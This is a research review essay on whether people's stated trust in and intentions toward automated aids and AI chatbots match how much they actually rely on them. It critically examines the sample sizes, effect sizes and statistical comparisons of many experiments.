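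In Patton's experiment on warehouse management, participants used automation more when they had higher trust and lower self-confidence. Making the task harder did not change how much they used it, but it didn't change their self-confidence either. In a second experiment, participants identified hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. Their use of automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. Use was again related to the difference between trust and self-confidence, although Patton measured both only at the end.

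Wiczorek and Meyer found that reliance was related to trust but not to self-confidence. Their 80 students inspected pictures of products and decided which ones were faulty, first alone and then with an aid. Half had an aid that was right 90% of the time, and the others had one that was right 70% of the time and was worse than they were at detecting faults. Students used the poor aid as well as the good one. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students treated the task as teamwork and gave the aid a share of the decisions, without considering whether they or the aid were better at it.

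The different tasks may explain the disagreement. Patton's participants chose whether to use automation, which prompts people to compare the aid with themselves. The students saw the aid's recommendation for every picture, whether they wanted it or not. The measures also differed. Patton subtracted self-confidence from trust, and that difference can be related to use even if only trust or only self-confidence matters.

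Workload can also make people rely on an aid that they don't particularly trust. An operator with too much to do may have no time to check the automation, let alone do the task by hand. Patton cites four studies in which people depended on automation more as their tasks became harder, although other studies found the opposite. If everyone is too busy to work without the aid, those who distrust it will use it about as much as those who trust it, so the correlation between trust and reliance will be close to zero.

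Workload also makes monitoring harder to interpret. Patton describes a study by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people looked at the automated task less as their workload rose, even though their trust fell. An observer who interpreted fewer glances as a sign of trust would have wrongly concluded that trust had risen.

Reliance also depends on the alternatives. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* describes students who avoided experts for fear of looking incompetent. It argues that increasing students' trust in experts won't make them ask for help more often if this fear remains.

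In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had people screen X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and what they believed was another person. Participants often ignored both. Among those who took advice, people who liked the automated aid more than the human came to rely on it more during the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither liking nor trusting one adviser more than the other was significantly related to which one they followed.

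## Do people rely as much as they say they will?

A correlation between statements and behaviour can't show whether people in general rely more or less than they say. The most direct evidence on this comes from Yu and colleagues, who gave people 12 kinds of short task, such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. Each kind had an easy and a harder version. The easy sum was 27 + 56, for example, and the harder one had seven numbers. Even the harder tasks took less than five minutes without help.

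In the first experiment, 498 Americans each did four tasks and could use or ignore a chatbot below the answer box. Other people read the tasks without doing them and chose how they would prefer to complete each one, "Independently" or "With the help of an AI model".

| | Preferred AI | Used AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 20% | 38% | 18 points |
| Harder tasks | 46% | 57% | 11 points |
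| All tasks | 33% | 47% | 14 points |

The gap was significant for eight of the twelve easy tasks and three of the twelve harder ones. On five tasks, an average of about 2% of people preferred AI, but between 21% and 54% used it. The 54% figure, for thinking of another word for "enjoy", may be too high, because the paper's statistical model estimates a gap of 32 percentage points for that task.

### The time people expect to save

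The people who stated a preference also predicted how long the tasks would take. The researchers randomly assigned another 1,001 people to work alone or use the chatbot, and timed them.

| Average time per task | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Observed | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well but expected using the chatbot to take half as long as it did. Writing prompts alone took 49 seconds on average, more than people had predicted for the whole task. The observed saving of 7.5 seconds was not significant, and on easy tasks the chatbot made people 10 seconds slower.

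This error may help explain why people use AI for simple tasks, but it doesn't explain why they use it more than they say. The same people who expected to save almost a minute preferred AI for only a third of the tasks. If they had known the true saving, they would have had even less reason to choose AI, and the gap between stated and actual use would probably have been wider.

People assigned to use the chatbot reported less effort than those who worked alone (1.74 versus 2.36 on a seven-point scale), so using it wasn't necessarily a mistake. In the first experiment, people reported slightly more effort with AI, but they chose when to use it and may have done so for the tasks they found hardest.

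Carry-over from earlier use can explain part of the gap. People who had to start with the chatbot used it more for later tasks than people who had started by working alone. A control group that began with a personality questionnaire used it about as often as those who had started alone. Starting with the chatbot therefore increased later use, and starting alone did not reduce it.

The people who only stated preferences had no chance to get into this habit. Suppose someone uses the chatbot at the lower of that experiment's two rates, 27.7%, until they have used it once, and at the higher rate, 44.5%, after that. Over four tasks, they would average about 33%, which is 6 points higher than if the first use had no effect on later ones. If choosing to use the chatbot once has the same effect as having to use it twice, this would account for about a third of the 18-point gap on easy tasks.

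### Did people misjudge themselves?

Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, so the groups may have differed in ways that affected the result. Their statistical model adjusts for how much people enjoy thinking but not for attitude to AI, although only attitude predicted use of the chatbot. But by the paper's estimates, the groups' average attitudes would have to differ by about four points on a ten-point scale to produce the whole gap, which is implausible for two samples recruited through the same website to represent American adults.

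The wording of the question is a bigger problem, because someone can prefer to do a sum alone and still expect to use the chatbot. The question also allowed only two answers. A person who correctly expects to use AI for two out of five similar tasks would choose "Independently" every time, because that is the more likely outcome for each task. Their stated rate would be 0% and their actual rate 40%. This could explain much of the gap on tasks that few people use AI for. It is a less obvious explanation for the gap on the harder tasks, where people chose to use AI more than half the time and the same rounding could have raised the stated rate. Asking for a percentage would avoid this rounding.

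The researchers also counted any prompt as use. Some participants prompted the chatbot to check an answer they had worked out themselves, or because they were curious what it would write. They could truthfully have said that they preferred to work independently.

Finally, the chatbot was already on the screen. One participant explained, "I used AI because it was there." At home, the same person would have to open an app or a website first. Still, in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an experiment with an optional built-in assistant and a guided tutorial, use was high but not universal. Some people also look for AI when it isn't provided. The researchers told the control group not to seek outside help, but they suspected 13% of using AI, based on signs such as sudden jumps in answer length after someone left the page.

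So people used the chatbot more than a similar group said they would prefer to. It is much less certain how wrong people would have been if asked to forecast their own use.

### Good opinions and little use

Earlier research found people who thought highly of an aid but did not use it. Lee and See cite Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), who found that people preferred automated aids to human ones but rejected the automated aids' help more often. Their three experiments involved nearly 275 students, who also tended to rely on themselves rather than on either kind of aid.

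*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports figures from a 1999 account of experiments with the same kind of task. Students saw about 200 pictures of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Before starting, some estimated how many mistakes their aid would make. They expected 14 from a computer program and 46 from another student.

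In some of the experiments, students saw the program's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the program's would count on ten randomly chosen pictures, with a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer. Of the students who had just learned that the program had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers.

These students gave up some money, but probably not much. If a student is wrong 20% of the time and the program 10%, choosing the program earns an average of 50 cents more. Some may have been willing to give that up to be paid for their own work. One wrote that "anything earned should be based on how well I did or didn't do".

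The experiments are weak evidence that people overstate their future reliance. Students estimated how many mistakes the program would make, but they could expect few mistakes and still intend to use their own answers. They also made these estimates before the task and their choice after it, when they had seen the program's mistakes.

In another experiment, students saw the program's answer before giving their own. They were wrong in 27% of cases when the program was wrong and 13% when it was right. This difference shows that students used the program's advice, but not that they used it too much. Anyone who gives an aid's advice any weight will make more mistakes when the aid is wrong, even if they use it as well as possible. The 2001 report nevertheless concludes that people over-relied on the program when they saw its answer first and under-relied on it when they saw its answer last.

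Recent studies have found under-use too. *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compared people's performance with what they could have achieved by making the best possible use of a diagnostic aid. People fell furthest short when the aid was most accurate and when the task was hardest. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) found that people handed over too few decisions to both an AI and a human, even after learning that both outperformed them.

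In that study, however, people were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, the opposite of what Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2002. Dzindolet's group suggested that they got their result because people expect automation to be almost perfect and are disappointed when it fails. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that newer research has found evidence against this idea.

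People's general preferences can also be poor predictors of how they use advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast world events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how much either kind of advice persuaded them. Persuasion depended more on how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was.

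### Hypothetical and paid choices

People can gain or lose money by using an aid, but not by saying whether they would use one. Whether this matters depends on the decision. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes work by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, who found that people chose differently between gambles when they would really receive the winnings. Holt and Laury argued that people can't imagine how they would behave when a lot of money is at stake. But *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) found no significant difference between paid and hypothetical choices about receiving money sooner or later, and the hypothetical answers were no more variable.

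*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) compared unpaid and paid choices in a study of AI advice. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films and could ask an AI for advice on each. Those in the paid groups gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

| Share of questions on which people asked the AI | Unpaid | Paid |
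|---|---|---|
| Stakes explained once | 91% | 82% |
| Reminder before every question | 88% | 76% |

Yu and colleagues did not pay participants for accuracy. If payment had also reduced use of their chatbot by 8 to 12 points without changing people's stated preferences, more than half of their 14-point gap would have disappeared. But Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong. Payment could increase use of a chatbot that adds numbers correctly.

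Both their paid and unpaid participants decided whether to ask a real AI, so neither group answered a hypothetical question. The experiments by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf had real payments but no hypothetical version for comparison. The meta-analysis *Not all AI is created equal* compared studies with and without real consequences, and found no significant difference in people's reluctance to use AI instead of a human.

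Researchers could test this directly with a method from *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, another paper by the same two economists. The method varies how much people earn for handing control to an algorithm. Someone who hands over control only for an extra €1 values keeping it at about €1. One group could make these choices for real money while another only imagined them, with either an algorithm or a human adviser. The difference between the groups would show how much hypothetical choices differ from real ones.

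### Why the gap can go either way

People who answer a question about an aid don't feel the effort of using it or of working without it. They may use it less than they said if it takes time to set up, and more if the task is tedious and the aid is readily available, as with the chatbot, where many people simply pasted in the instructions.

People usually use an algorithm less after seeing it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that they avoid it even when it is better than human forecasters. But feedback doesn't always have this effect. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, describe earlier studies in which people preferred algorithms until they received feedback, and others with the opposite pattern. On the simple tasks, people had little reason for disappointment, since only about 2% of the answers they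 gave with the chatbot's help were wrong or of poor quality.

People also use an aid less when they are confident in their own skill, especially when the alternative is their own judgement. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people generally preferred an algorithm's advice to another person's, but less so when choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters used algorithmic advice less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. If people become more confident as they practise a task, they may rely on the aid less than they said they would at the start. Confidence can also fall. One person who used the chatbot said they had become anxious about getting an answer wrong in a study.

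People may also give the answer that makes them look good. Few would want to admit needing AI to add 27 and 56, and one participant in Yu and colleagues' third experiment wrote that using AI felt like cheating. They may therefore understate how much they will use it. In a company whose managers promote AI, employees might instead exaggerate their future use. None of the experiments tested this explanation. Researchers could do so by comparing anonymous answers with answers given to an employer.

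Habits are hard to predict because people may not notice that they are making a choice. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish between failing to recognise that there are two options, misjudging which is better, and knowingly choosing the worse one. A person who keeps typing into an open chatbot, or an operator who keeps working by hand, may be failing to recognise that there is another option. In Lee and Moray's experiments, according to the 2001 report, people seldom changed which parts of a simulated juice plant they ran automatically, even after something had failed. Habit can therefore keep use above or below what people said it would be, depending on how they started.

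### Can stated rates be corrected?

The simplest correction is to add the 14-point gap to every stated rate, but neither this nor multiplying by 47/33 works reliably, even on the data the corrections came from. For the chatbot tasks, adding 14 points gives 34% on easy tasks and 60% on harder ones, fairly close to the observed 38% and 57%. Multiplying gives 28% and 66%, which is much less accurate. For the five tasks on which almost nobody preferred AI, adding 14 points gives about 16%, but at least 21% of people used AI on each.

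If people have to choose between an aid's answers and their own, as the students with the coupons did, raising their stated reliance could make a forecast worse. Lowering it isn't justified either, because those students never said how often they would choose the program.

A correction from stated to actual reliance is therefore defensible only if it is measured in the setting where it will be used. For example, an airport could ask all its screeners how often they will open the bags that a new scanner marks, then watch a random sample of them use it for a few weeks. If the share of marked bags they open is 10 percentage points lower than they said, the airport could lower its forecast for the other screeners by the same amount. It would need to measure the gap again if it changed the scanner, the question or the time screeners have for each bag.

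## Do experimental changes move statements and behaviour together?

The airport would have to measure the gap again after changing its scanner, because the change might not affect screeners' statements and behaviour equally. When researchers compare conditions, they may find that both change, only statements change, only behaviour changes, or neither changes.

Few experiments measure both statements and behaviour. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI that can make mistakes. Nearly all measured reliance, but the review's table lists only two as examining whether people were sceptical of the answers. Experiments that measure both statements and behaviour usually ask people about trust or the quality of the advice, and seldom about their intentions.

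*Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), by Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran, provides a benchmark from general psychology for how much behaviour changes when intentions do. It combined 47 experiments in which a treatment had significantly strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by a d of 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36, a little more than half as much. The true ratio may be higher, because selecting experiments with a significant effect on intentions tends to exaggerate that effect. Still, it seems normal for what people say to change more than what they do.

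### How to compare the two effects

Chance alone can make an effect significant on one measure and not the other, though researchers who find this pattern often conclude that the two measures respond differently. Suppose 64 people use an aid with a new display and another 64 use it with the old one. The new display raises observed reliance by d = 0.40 (p = .02) and stated intention by d = 0.30 (p = .09). Only the effect on behaviour is significant, but the two effects differ by just 0.10.

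To test that difference in people who provided both measures, the researchers can divide each score by its standard deviation within groups, which puts intention and reliance on a common scale. They then subtract each person's intention score from their reliance score and compare the average result between the two displays. If intention and reliance correlate at .15 within groups, the standard error of the difference between the effects is:

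√[4(1 − r)/n per group] = √(4 × 0.85/64) = 0.23

The difference of 0.10 is less than half its standard error (p = .66). Its confidence interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.55, so the display might have changed behaviour much more than intentions, or somewhat less.

Even if two effects are equal, a study with 80% power to detect each will find one significant and the other not about 30% of the time. With 50% power, this happens about 45% of the time.

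A study can also fail to detect a real change in behaviour because it is smaller than the change in statements. If a treatment raises intentions by a d of 0.40, and behaviour changes in the proportion Webb and Sheeran found, behaviour rises by about 0.22. A study with 100 people per group has 81% power to detect the change in intentions but only 34% power to detect the change in behaviour. Its most likely result is therefore a significant change in intentions but not in behaviour.

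Whether trust or reliance appears to change more also depends on the scale. Suppose a more accurate aid raises trust from 50 to 60 on a 100-point scale, and raises the share of advice that people follow from 50% to 55%. Trust rose twice as much in points. But if the standard deviation is 20 points for trust and 10 percentage points for reliance, d is 0.5 for both.

Standardising creates a different problem, because attenuation lowers d more for some measures than for others. A true d of 0.50 shrinks to 0.42 on a questionnaire with a reliability of .70, but to 0.20 on a single yes-or-no decision. Forecasts given as percentages avoid much of this problem, because researchers can compare them directly with the observed percentages.

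### When both change

The broadest evidence comes from experiments that varied an aid's accuracy. Patton and Wickens found that as accuracy increased, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. This two-to-one ratio is close to Webb and Sheeran's, although theirs concerns intentions rather than trust, and the comparison depends on the units. An organisation that used trust ratings to predict how much more its staff would use an improved aid would probably overestimate the increase.

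Statements and behaviour can also change at different times. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people drove a simulated car that could steer and keep its speed by itself, first in sunny weather. In the second drive, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly four times, and the drivers believed that half of their pay depended on how well they drove. They reported less trust in the second drive, took over the steering more often and watched the road more. Everyone had the sunny drive first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the change.

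In a third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell immediately and recovered gradually, while monitoring rose as soon as the failure started and fell as soon as it ended. A researcher who measured both shortly after a failure might have found low trust and normal monitoring, and wrongly concluded that the failure affected only what people said.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues show how much feedback matters. In the first experiment, students received feedback. When the model had a poor track record, their switch rate was lower (61%, against 95% with a perfect record), and they also said they were less likely to follow the model.

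In the third experiment, again with feedback, only 21% of students switched to the answer of a model that had always been wrong. The figure is so much lower because the last conversation was about a question that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, instead of one on which the student had been very unsure. A model with a perfect record also persuaded fewer students on these questions, 67%. The track record had a similar effect in both experiments, since a good record multiplied the odds of switching by about 15 in the first and 12 in the third.

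Their fourth experiment provides better evidence that statements and behaviour can respond in the same way. In it, 263 people received advice from either an AI or another participant. Each adviser had been right in either all four earlier conversations or only two.

| | Right in two | Right in all four |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 55% | 90% |
| Switched to the human's answer | 45% | 51% |

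People who had talked to an AI with a perfect record also said they were more likely to follow it. For human advisers, the record had no significant effect on either measure. Jones and colleagues compared the two kinds of adviser directly and found that the record mattered more for AI, both for switching (p = .002) and for the stated likelihood of following the adviser (p = .048). This direct comparison is more convincing than separate significant results, although it doesn't show that the two measures changed equally.

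Not every statement followed this pattern. People noticed that the better human advisers made fewer errors, but this changed neither their stated willingness to follow those advisers nor how often they switched.

### When opinions fall more than reliance

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways to discourage over-reliance on a language model, using data from 397 of the 400 people recruited. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone and then again with the model's advice, which was wrong half the time on the logic questions.

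A control group saw ordinary advice. A second group saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with the words the model was least certain of highlighted in red or pink. A fourth group saw advice that contained the reasoning but not the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

On the logic questions, people followed wrong advice less often when the advice had highlighting or no final answer, but they also tended to follow right advice less often. Only the reminder significantly improved how often people followed right advice relative to wrong advice. None of the three changes did so for the jars.

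Afterwards, people rated how accurate and helpful the advice was and whether it had made them more confident. Highlighting lowered these ratings, but of the three interventions it had the least effect on reliance. A designer who saw only the ratings could easily have expected highlighting to change behaviour a lot. People may have found the highlighted text unpleasant or confusing but used the advice anyway.

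Confidence was also a poor guide to whether people had relied on the model appropriately. It generally rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than when they had made the right choice.

Bo and colleagues calculated that they needed 200 answers per condition, and got them by asking 100 people two questions of each type. Two answers from the same person are not independent, so the study probably had less power than they planned. Some of the differences they describe as not significant could be real.

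### When only statements change

Maier and colleagues found that people rated AI advisers much more favourably than human advisers, but found no significant difference in how much people donated. Of the 572 participants, 149 served as advisers and 423 decided how to divide £97 between themselves and a charity. People advised by the AI rated their adviser as more rational (d = 0.98) and more trustworthy (d = 0.92) than people advised by a human did. They also rated the advice as more convincing (d = 0.91) and of higher quality (d = 0.89). Average donations were £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was significant.

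The two adviser groups differed in donations by a d of about 0.1. The effect on trustworthiness was larger by at least 0.8. With about 147 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is about 0.17, so the difference is much too large to be due to chance. The type of adviser therefore affected opinions more than donations.

People may still have relied more on one kind of adviser than the other. When advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, so following either would have led to almost the same donation. The AI named an amount in 64% of conversations and the humans in 33%. Suppose people would have given £28 without advice, and moved halfway towards the AI's suggestions but only a quarter of the way towards the humans'. Average donations would then differ by about £2, less than half of the £4.40 gap the study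 could reliably detect.

In 87% of conversations, the AI also affirmed what people already planned to do, compared with 47% for human advisers. Someone who completely trusts an adviser has no reason to change a plan the adviser calls good. Calculating the weight of advice for conversations in which the adviser named an amount would come closer to measuring reliance.

Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second experiment, in which 128 students received no feedback. In the last conversation, 90% switched to the model's answer when the model had always been right, and 89% switched when it had always been wrong. But the students rated the misleading model as wrong more often, at 4.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.0 for the accurate model.

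Students rated their likelihood of following the accurate model in future at 4.5 and the misleading one at 3.9, which was not a significant difference. The clear change was in their beliefs about the model's accuracy rather than in their intention to rely on it. In the third experiment, neither rating differed significantly among people who had received no feedback.

The behavioural result is also less certain than the nearly identical percentages suggest. The confidence interval for the gap between 90% and 89% runs from about −12 to 14 percentage points. Whether behaviour changed in this experiment also depends on which conversations are counted. In the first four, when the model disagreed with them, students adopted the misleading model's answer in 53% of cases and the accurate model's in 83%. They had felt very sure of their answers to those questions, so they may have recognised some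 of the bad arguments, and their later ratings could reflect these disagreements.

Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, asked 216 people to identify patients with heart disease and predict the results of football matches. Participants saw 12 facts about each case, but the AI that advised them used only six. The researchers let 109 people choose whether an expert, an algorithm or both should select those six facts, and assigned one of these methods to everyone else. The AI actually used the same six facts and gave the same advice under every method.

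| Method | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Expert and algorithm together | 47.7% |
| Expert | 32.1% |
| Algorithm | 20.2% |

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer in 45% of cases. Neither the method nor being able to choose it had a significant effect on this rate. Kornowicz and Thommes conclude that people relied equally on all three methods, but their estimates are too imprecise to show this. Someone who would switch in 45% of cases with the algorithm alone would switch in about 51% with the combined method (confidence interval about 41% to 60%). This difference is also in the same direction as the stated preferences.

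Choosing can magnify a small preference. If everyone thought the combined method was slightly better, everyone would choose it, even if they hardly cared. People who were assigned a method did not make this choice, and they could judge the six facts for themselves. The researchers acknowledge that the information about the method may have been too subtle to affect reliance. They also cite a study by Rabinovitch and colleagues in which people preferred a human adviser to an algorithm but used advice from both equally.

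Warnings can have a similar result. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which warnings and information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular AI-generated false claims. The principle of correspondence makes this less surprising, because an opinion of AI in general and a response to one claim have different targets.

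### When only behaviour changes

In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022), Solans and colleagues had people play an online game in which an aid suggested where to drill for oil. The aid's accuracy affected how people used it, but seemed to have less effect on how willing they later said they were to accept such an aid. The researchers suggest that players were only partly aware of how accurate the aid was.

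In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) varied an aid's accuracy within a single session. They analysed data from 80 online workers who judged whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares. After answering, participants saw the aid's recommendation and could change their answer. Over six blocks of 50 pictures, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. All participants rated their trust in the aid after every ten pictures.

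The switch rate rose by roughly 10 percentage points over the session in the group whose aid improved, and fell by roughly 15 in the other group. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the pattern across blocks differed significantly between the groups (p < .001). The pattern for trust did not differ significantly (p = .74). Holland and colleagues conclude that people's dependence on an aid can change independently of their trust in it. They correctly tested the difference between the groups, but they did not test whether dependence had changed more than trust.

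The switch rate can also follow an aid's accuracy without any change in how people regard the aid. Suppose someone is right about 70% of the pictures on their own. They switch in 60% of disagreements when their first answer was wrong, because they tend to be unsure of those answers, and in 30% when it was right. If the aid is always right, they disagree with it only when they are wrong, so they switch 60% of the time. If the aid is right half of the time, 70% of the disagreements occur when their own answer was right. Their switch rate is then:

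0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 30% = 39%

The rate differs by 21 percentage points between the two aids, although the person treats every kind of disagreement the same way. This might partly explain the change that Holland and colleagues observed. They could check by calculating the switch rate separately for right and wrong first answers. If people had learned to depend more on the aid, or less, both rates should have changed.

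Kornowicz and Thommes mention work by Gogoll and Uhl in which behaviour also differed without a difference in trust. People preferred to delegate a task to a human rather than a machine, although they trusted both about equally.

### When neither changes

Peters and Scharlau tested whether telling people to be sceptical would protect them from wrong advice. They told 70 of the 131 participants that the AI was very good at sorting the images, despite some errors, and that they should use its advice. They gave the other 61 the same information, but added that human intuition was useful for spotting errors and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

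The cautious group accepted 76.8% of the advice and the other group 77.8%. Trust was 0.17 points lower in the cautious group on a seven-point scale, but the interval included zero. With groups of this size, the smallest detectable effect is about d = 0.49, so the instruction could have had a small effect on both acceptance and trust. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no difference in acceptance. But Peters and Scharlau calculated them as though all 28,296 decisions came from different people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

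The instruction slightly reduced how much correct advice improved people's sorting. It did not clearly reduce the harm from wrong advice, so if anything it made people less successful.

One possible reason is that people read the instruction only at the start. Peters and Scharlau suggest that repeated warnings might work better, and Bo and colleagues tested a reminder that appeared with every piece of advice. But a warning can fail even when it is in view. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which seeing the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not make medical students less likely to take its diagnostic advice.

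### Did trust rise when the advice got worse?

In the same experiment, according to the full paper's results, discussion and conclusion, people's trust fell and their distrust rose after the AI became less accurate. In *AI study shows*, a Paderborn University press release about the experiment, Peters also says that people trusted the AI less. But the paper's abstract and Peters's conference abstract, *Is a distrust instruction helpful when interacting with a fallible AI?*, both report that trust rose and distrust fell.

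The statistical tables add to the confusion because they seem to contradict the text. The AI was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% in three successive blocks, and then 90% again. People rated their trust five times, and Peters and Scharlau compared the third rating, made at the end of the 45% block, with the two before it. They list a positive weight for the third rating and negative weights for the earlier ones, so a positive result should mean that trust had risen. The result is 0.17, but they describe it as a fall. Other comparisons conflict with the text in the same way, so Peters and Scharlau may have listed the weights with the wrong signs.

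A fall in trust is more plausible, because the full paper consistently describes the ratings that way and people usually lose trust in an aid after seeing it fail. So the experiment is poor evidence that trust can rise as an aid gets worse.

Peters and Scharlau report how well people sorted the images in each phase, but not how often they followed the advice. Average d′ was about 2.0 before the AI got worse, 1.3 to 1.4 while it was worse, and 2.0 afterwards. Worse advice can lower performance without any change in reliance, so even a rise in trust would not show that statements and behaviour had moved in opposite directions.

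### Could these studies have detected a difference?

Patton and Wickens compared how fast trust and dependence changed, but the experiments described in detail here analysed statements and behaviour separately. For some of these experiments, the table shows the smallest difference between the effect on statements and the effect on behaviour that they could have detected with 80% power, assuming that statements and behaviour correlate at .15 within groups. The values are optimistic for Jones and colleagues, because they measured behaviour with a single yes-or-no decision.

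| Study | Conditions compared | People | Smallest detectable difference in d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | AI or human adviser | about 294 | 0.43 |
| Bo and colleagues | One intervention or none | about 200 | 0.52 |
| Jones and colleagues, fourth experiment | AI with a perfect or mixed record | 140 | 0.62 |
| Peters and Scharlau | Cautious or neutral instruction | 131 | 0.64 |
| Jones and colleagues, second experiment | Accurate or misleading model, no feedback | 85 | 0.80 |
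| Holland and colleagues | Rising or falling accuracy | 80 | 0.82 |

In Webb and Sheeran's benchmark, the average effects on intentions and behaviour differ by 0.30. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 296 people per group if intentions and behaviour correlate at .15, or 174 if they correlate at .50. None of the studies in the table had groups that large. Smaller studies can still report the difference between the two effects with its confidence interval, so that a later review can combine the results.

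## Why do experimental conditions often leave stated intentions unchanged?

A small sample is only one reason why a change to an aid may have no visible effect on stated intentions. The question may be too imprecise to detect a small shift, people may not notice the change, or the change may be unrelated to their reasons for using the aid. A null result alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, but the study's design and estimates can often rule some out.

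### Four experiments

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries used either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts to complete three tasks with the same factory data. After each task, they rated from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely) whether they would act on the information under three different conditions:

| Would act on the information | Chatbot minus dashboard | 95% interval | p |
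|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | −0.16 | −0.56 to 0.24 | .438 |
| After a colleague's second opinion | −0.14 | −0.47 to 0.18 | .378 |
| After checking it with another analytical tool | 0.51 | 0.13 to 0.90 | .009 |

The unit is the standard deviation of the ratings after allowing for differences between managers and between tasks. The researchers had chosen the first statement as their main measure, and its result is null. But the third result remains significant after a correction for testing three statements, so it would be wrong to say that the type of interface left intentions unchanged.

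That result is harder to interpret. Managers may have been happier to use the chatbot once they had checked it, or they may have felt a greater need to check it. The researchers wrote the three statements for this study and had not validated them.

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) tested whether a label changes people's opinions of AI that helps with driving. Their 478 online participants read a description of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then three short stories that used the same label. They then rated on a five-point scale whether they would use such AI in future or continue using it. The label had no significant effect on these ratings (p = .596). Converted to d, the estimate is about −0.05, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.13.

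*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* measured trust rather than intention. A concept bottleneck model first detects features that people can understand, such as time pressure in an email, and then bases its prediction on them. In the first study, 363 people judged whether ten emails were fraudulent. Some worked alone, while others saw the model's prediction, the prediction with the detected features, or the prediction with features they could correct. Average trust did not differ significantly among the three groups with AI support (p = .187). It also did not differ significantly in a second study, in which 342 people identified sparrows (p = .076).

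A fourth experiment found a clear change in intentions. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people play a student choosing courses with a human adviser. In half of the groups, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid choice. Depending on the group, the adviser later found the mistake in a rule book, asked an AI to check the choice, or received an automatic alert from an AI. Every participant ended up with a valid timetable. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to use the adviser again:

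| | No error | Visible error | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| Adviser could consult an AI | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI monitored automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

Across the three versions, a visible error lowered the rating by about 1.25 points, with an interval from roughly 0.8 to 1.7. The error accounted for 15% of the variation in ratings (η² = .15), which corresponds to a d of about 0.8. The type of AI involvement had no significant effect.

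The participants rated a human adviser, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about automated aids. Kim and colleagues call the rating a "behavioral proxy", although no participant chose whether to use the adviser again. Still, their result shows that a single question can detect a change in intentions when people have an obvious reason to change their minds.

### Did the study have enough people?

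A confidence interval shows which effects a study could have missed. The label study was large enough for its interval to make a medium effect on intention very unlikely. Dorsch and Deroy based its sample size on a pilot with 43 people, which was too small to predict the effect well, but the main study is still informative.

The comparison of the chatbot and the dashboard is less conclusive because its interval for acting on the information alone includes both a moderate preference for the dashboard and a small one for the chatbot. The concept bottleneck paper reports only p values for trust, so readers can't tell how large a difference remains plausible. With about 90 people in each group, a two-group comparison could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.42 or larger.

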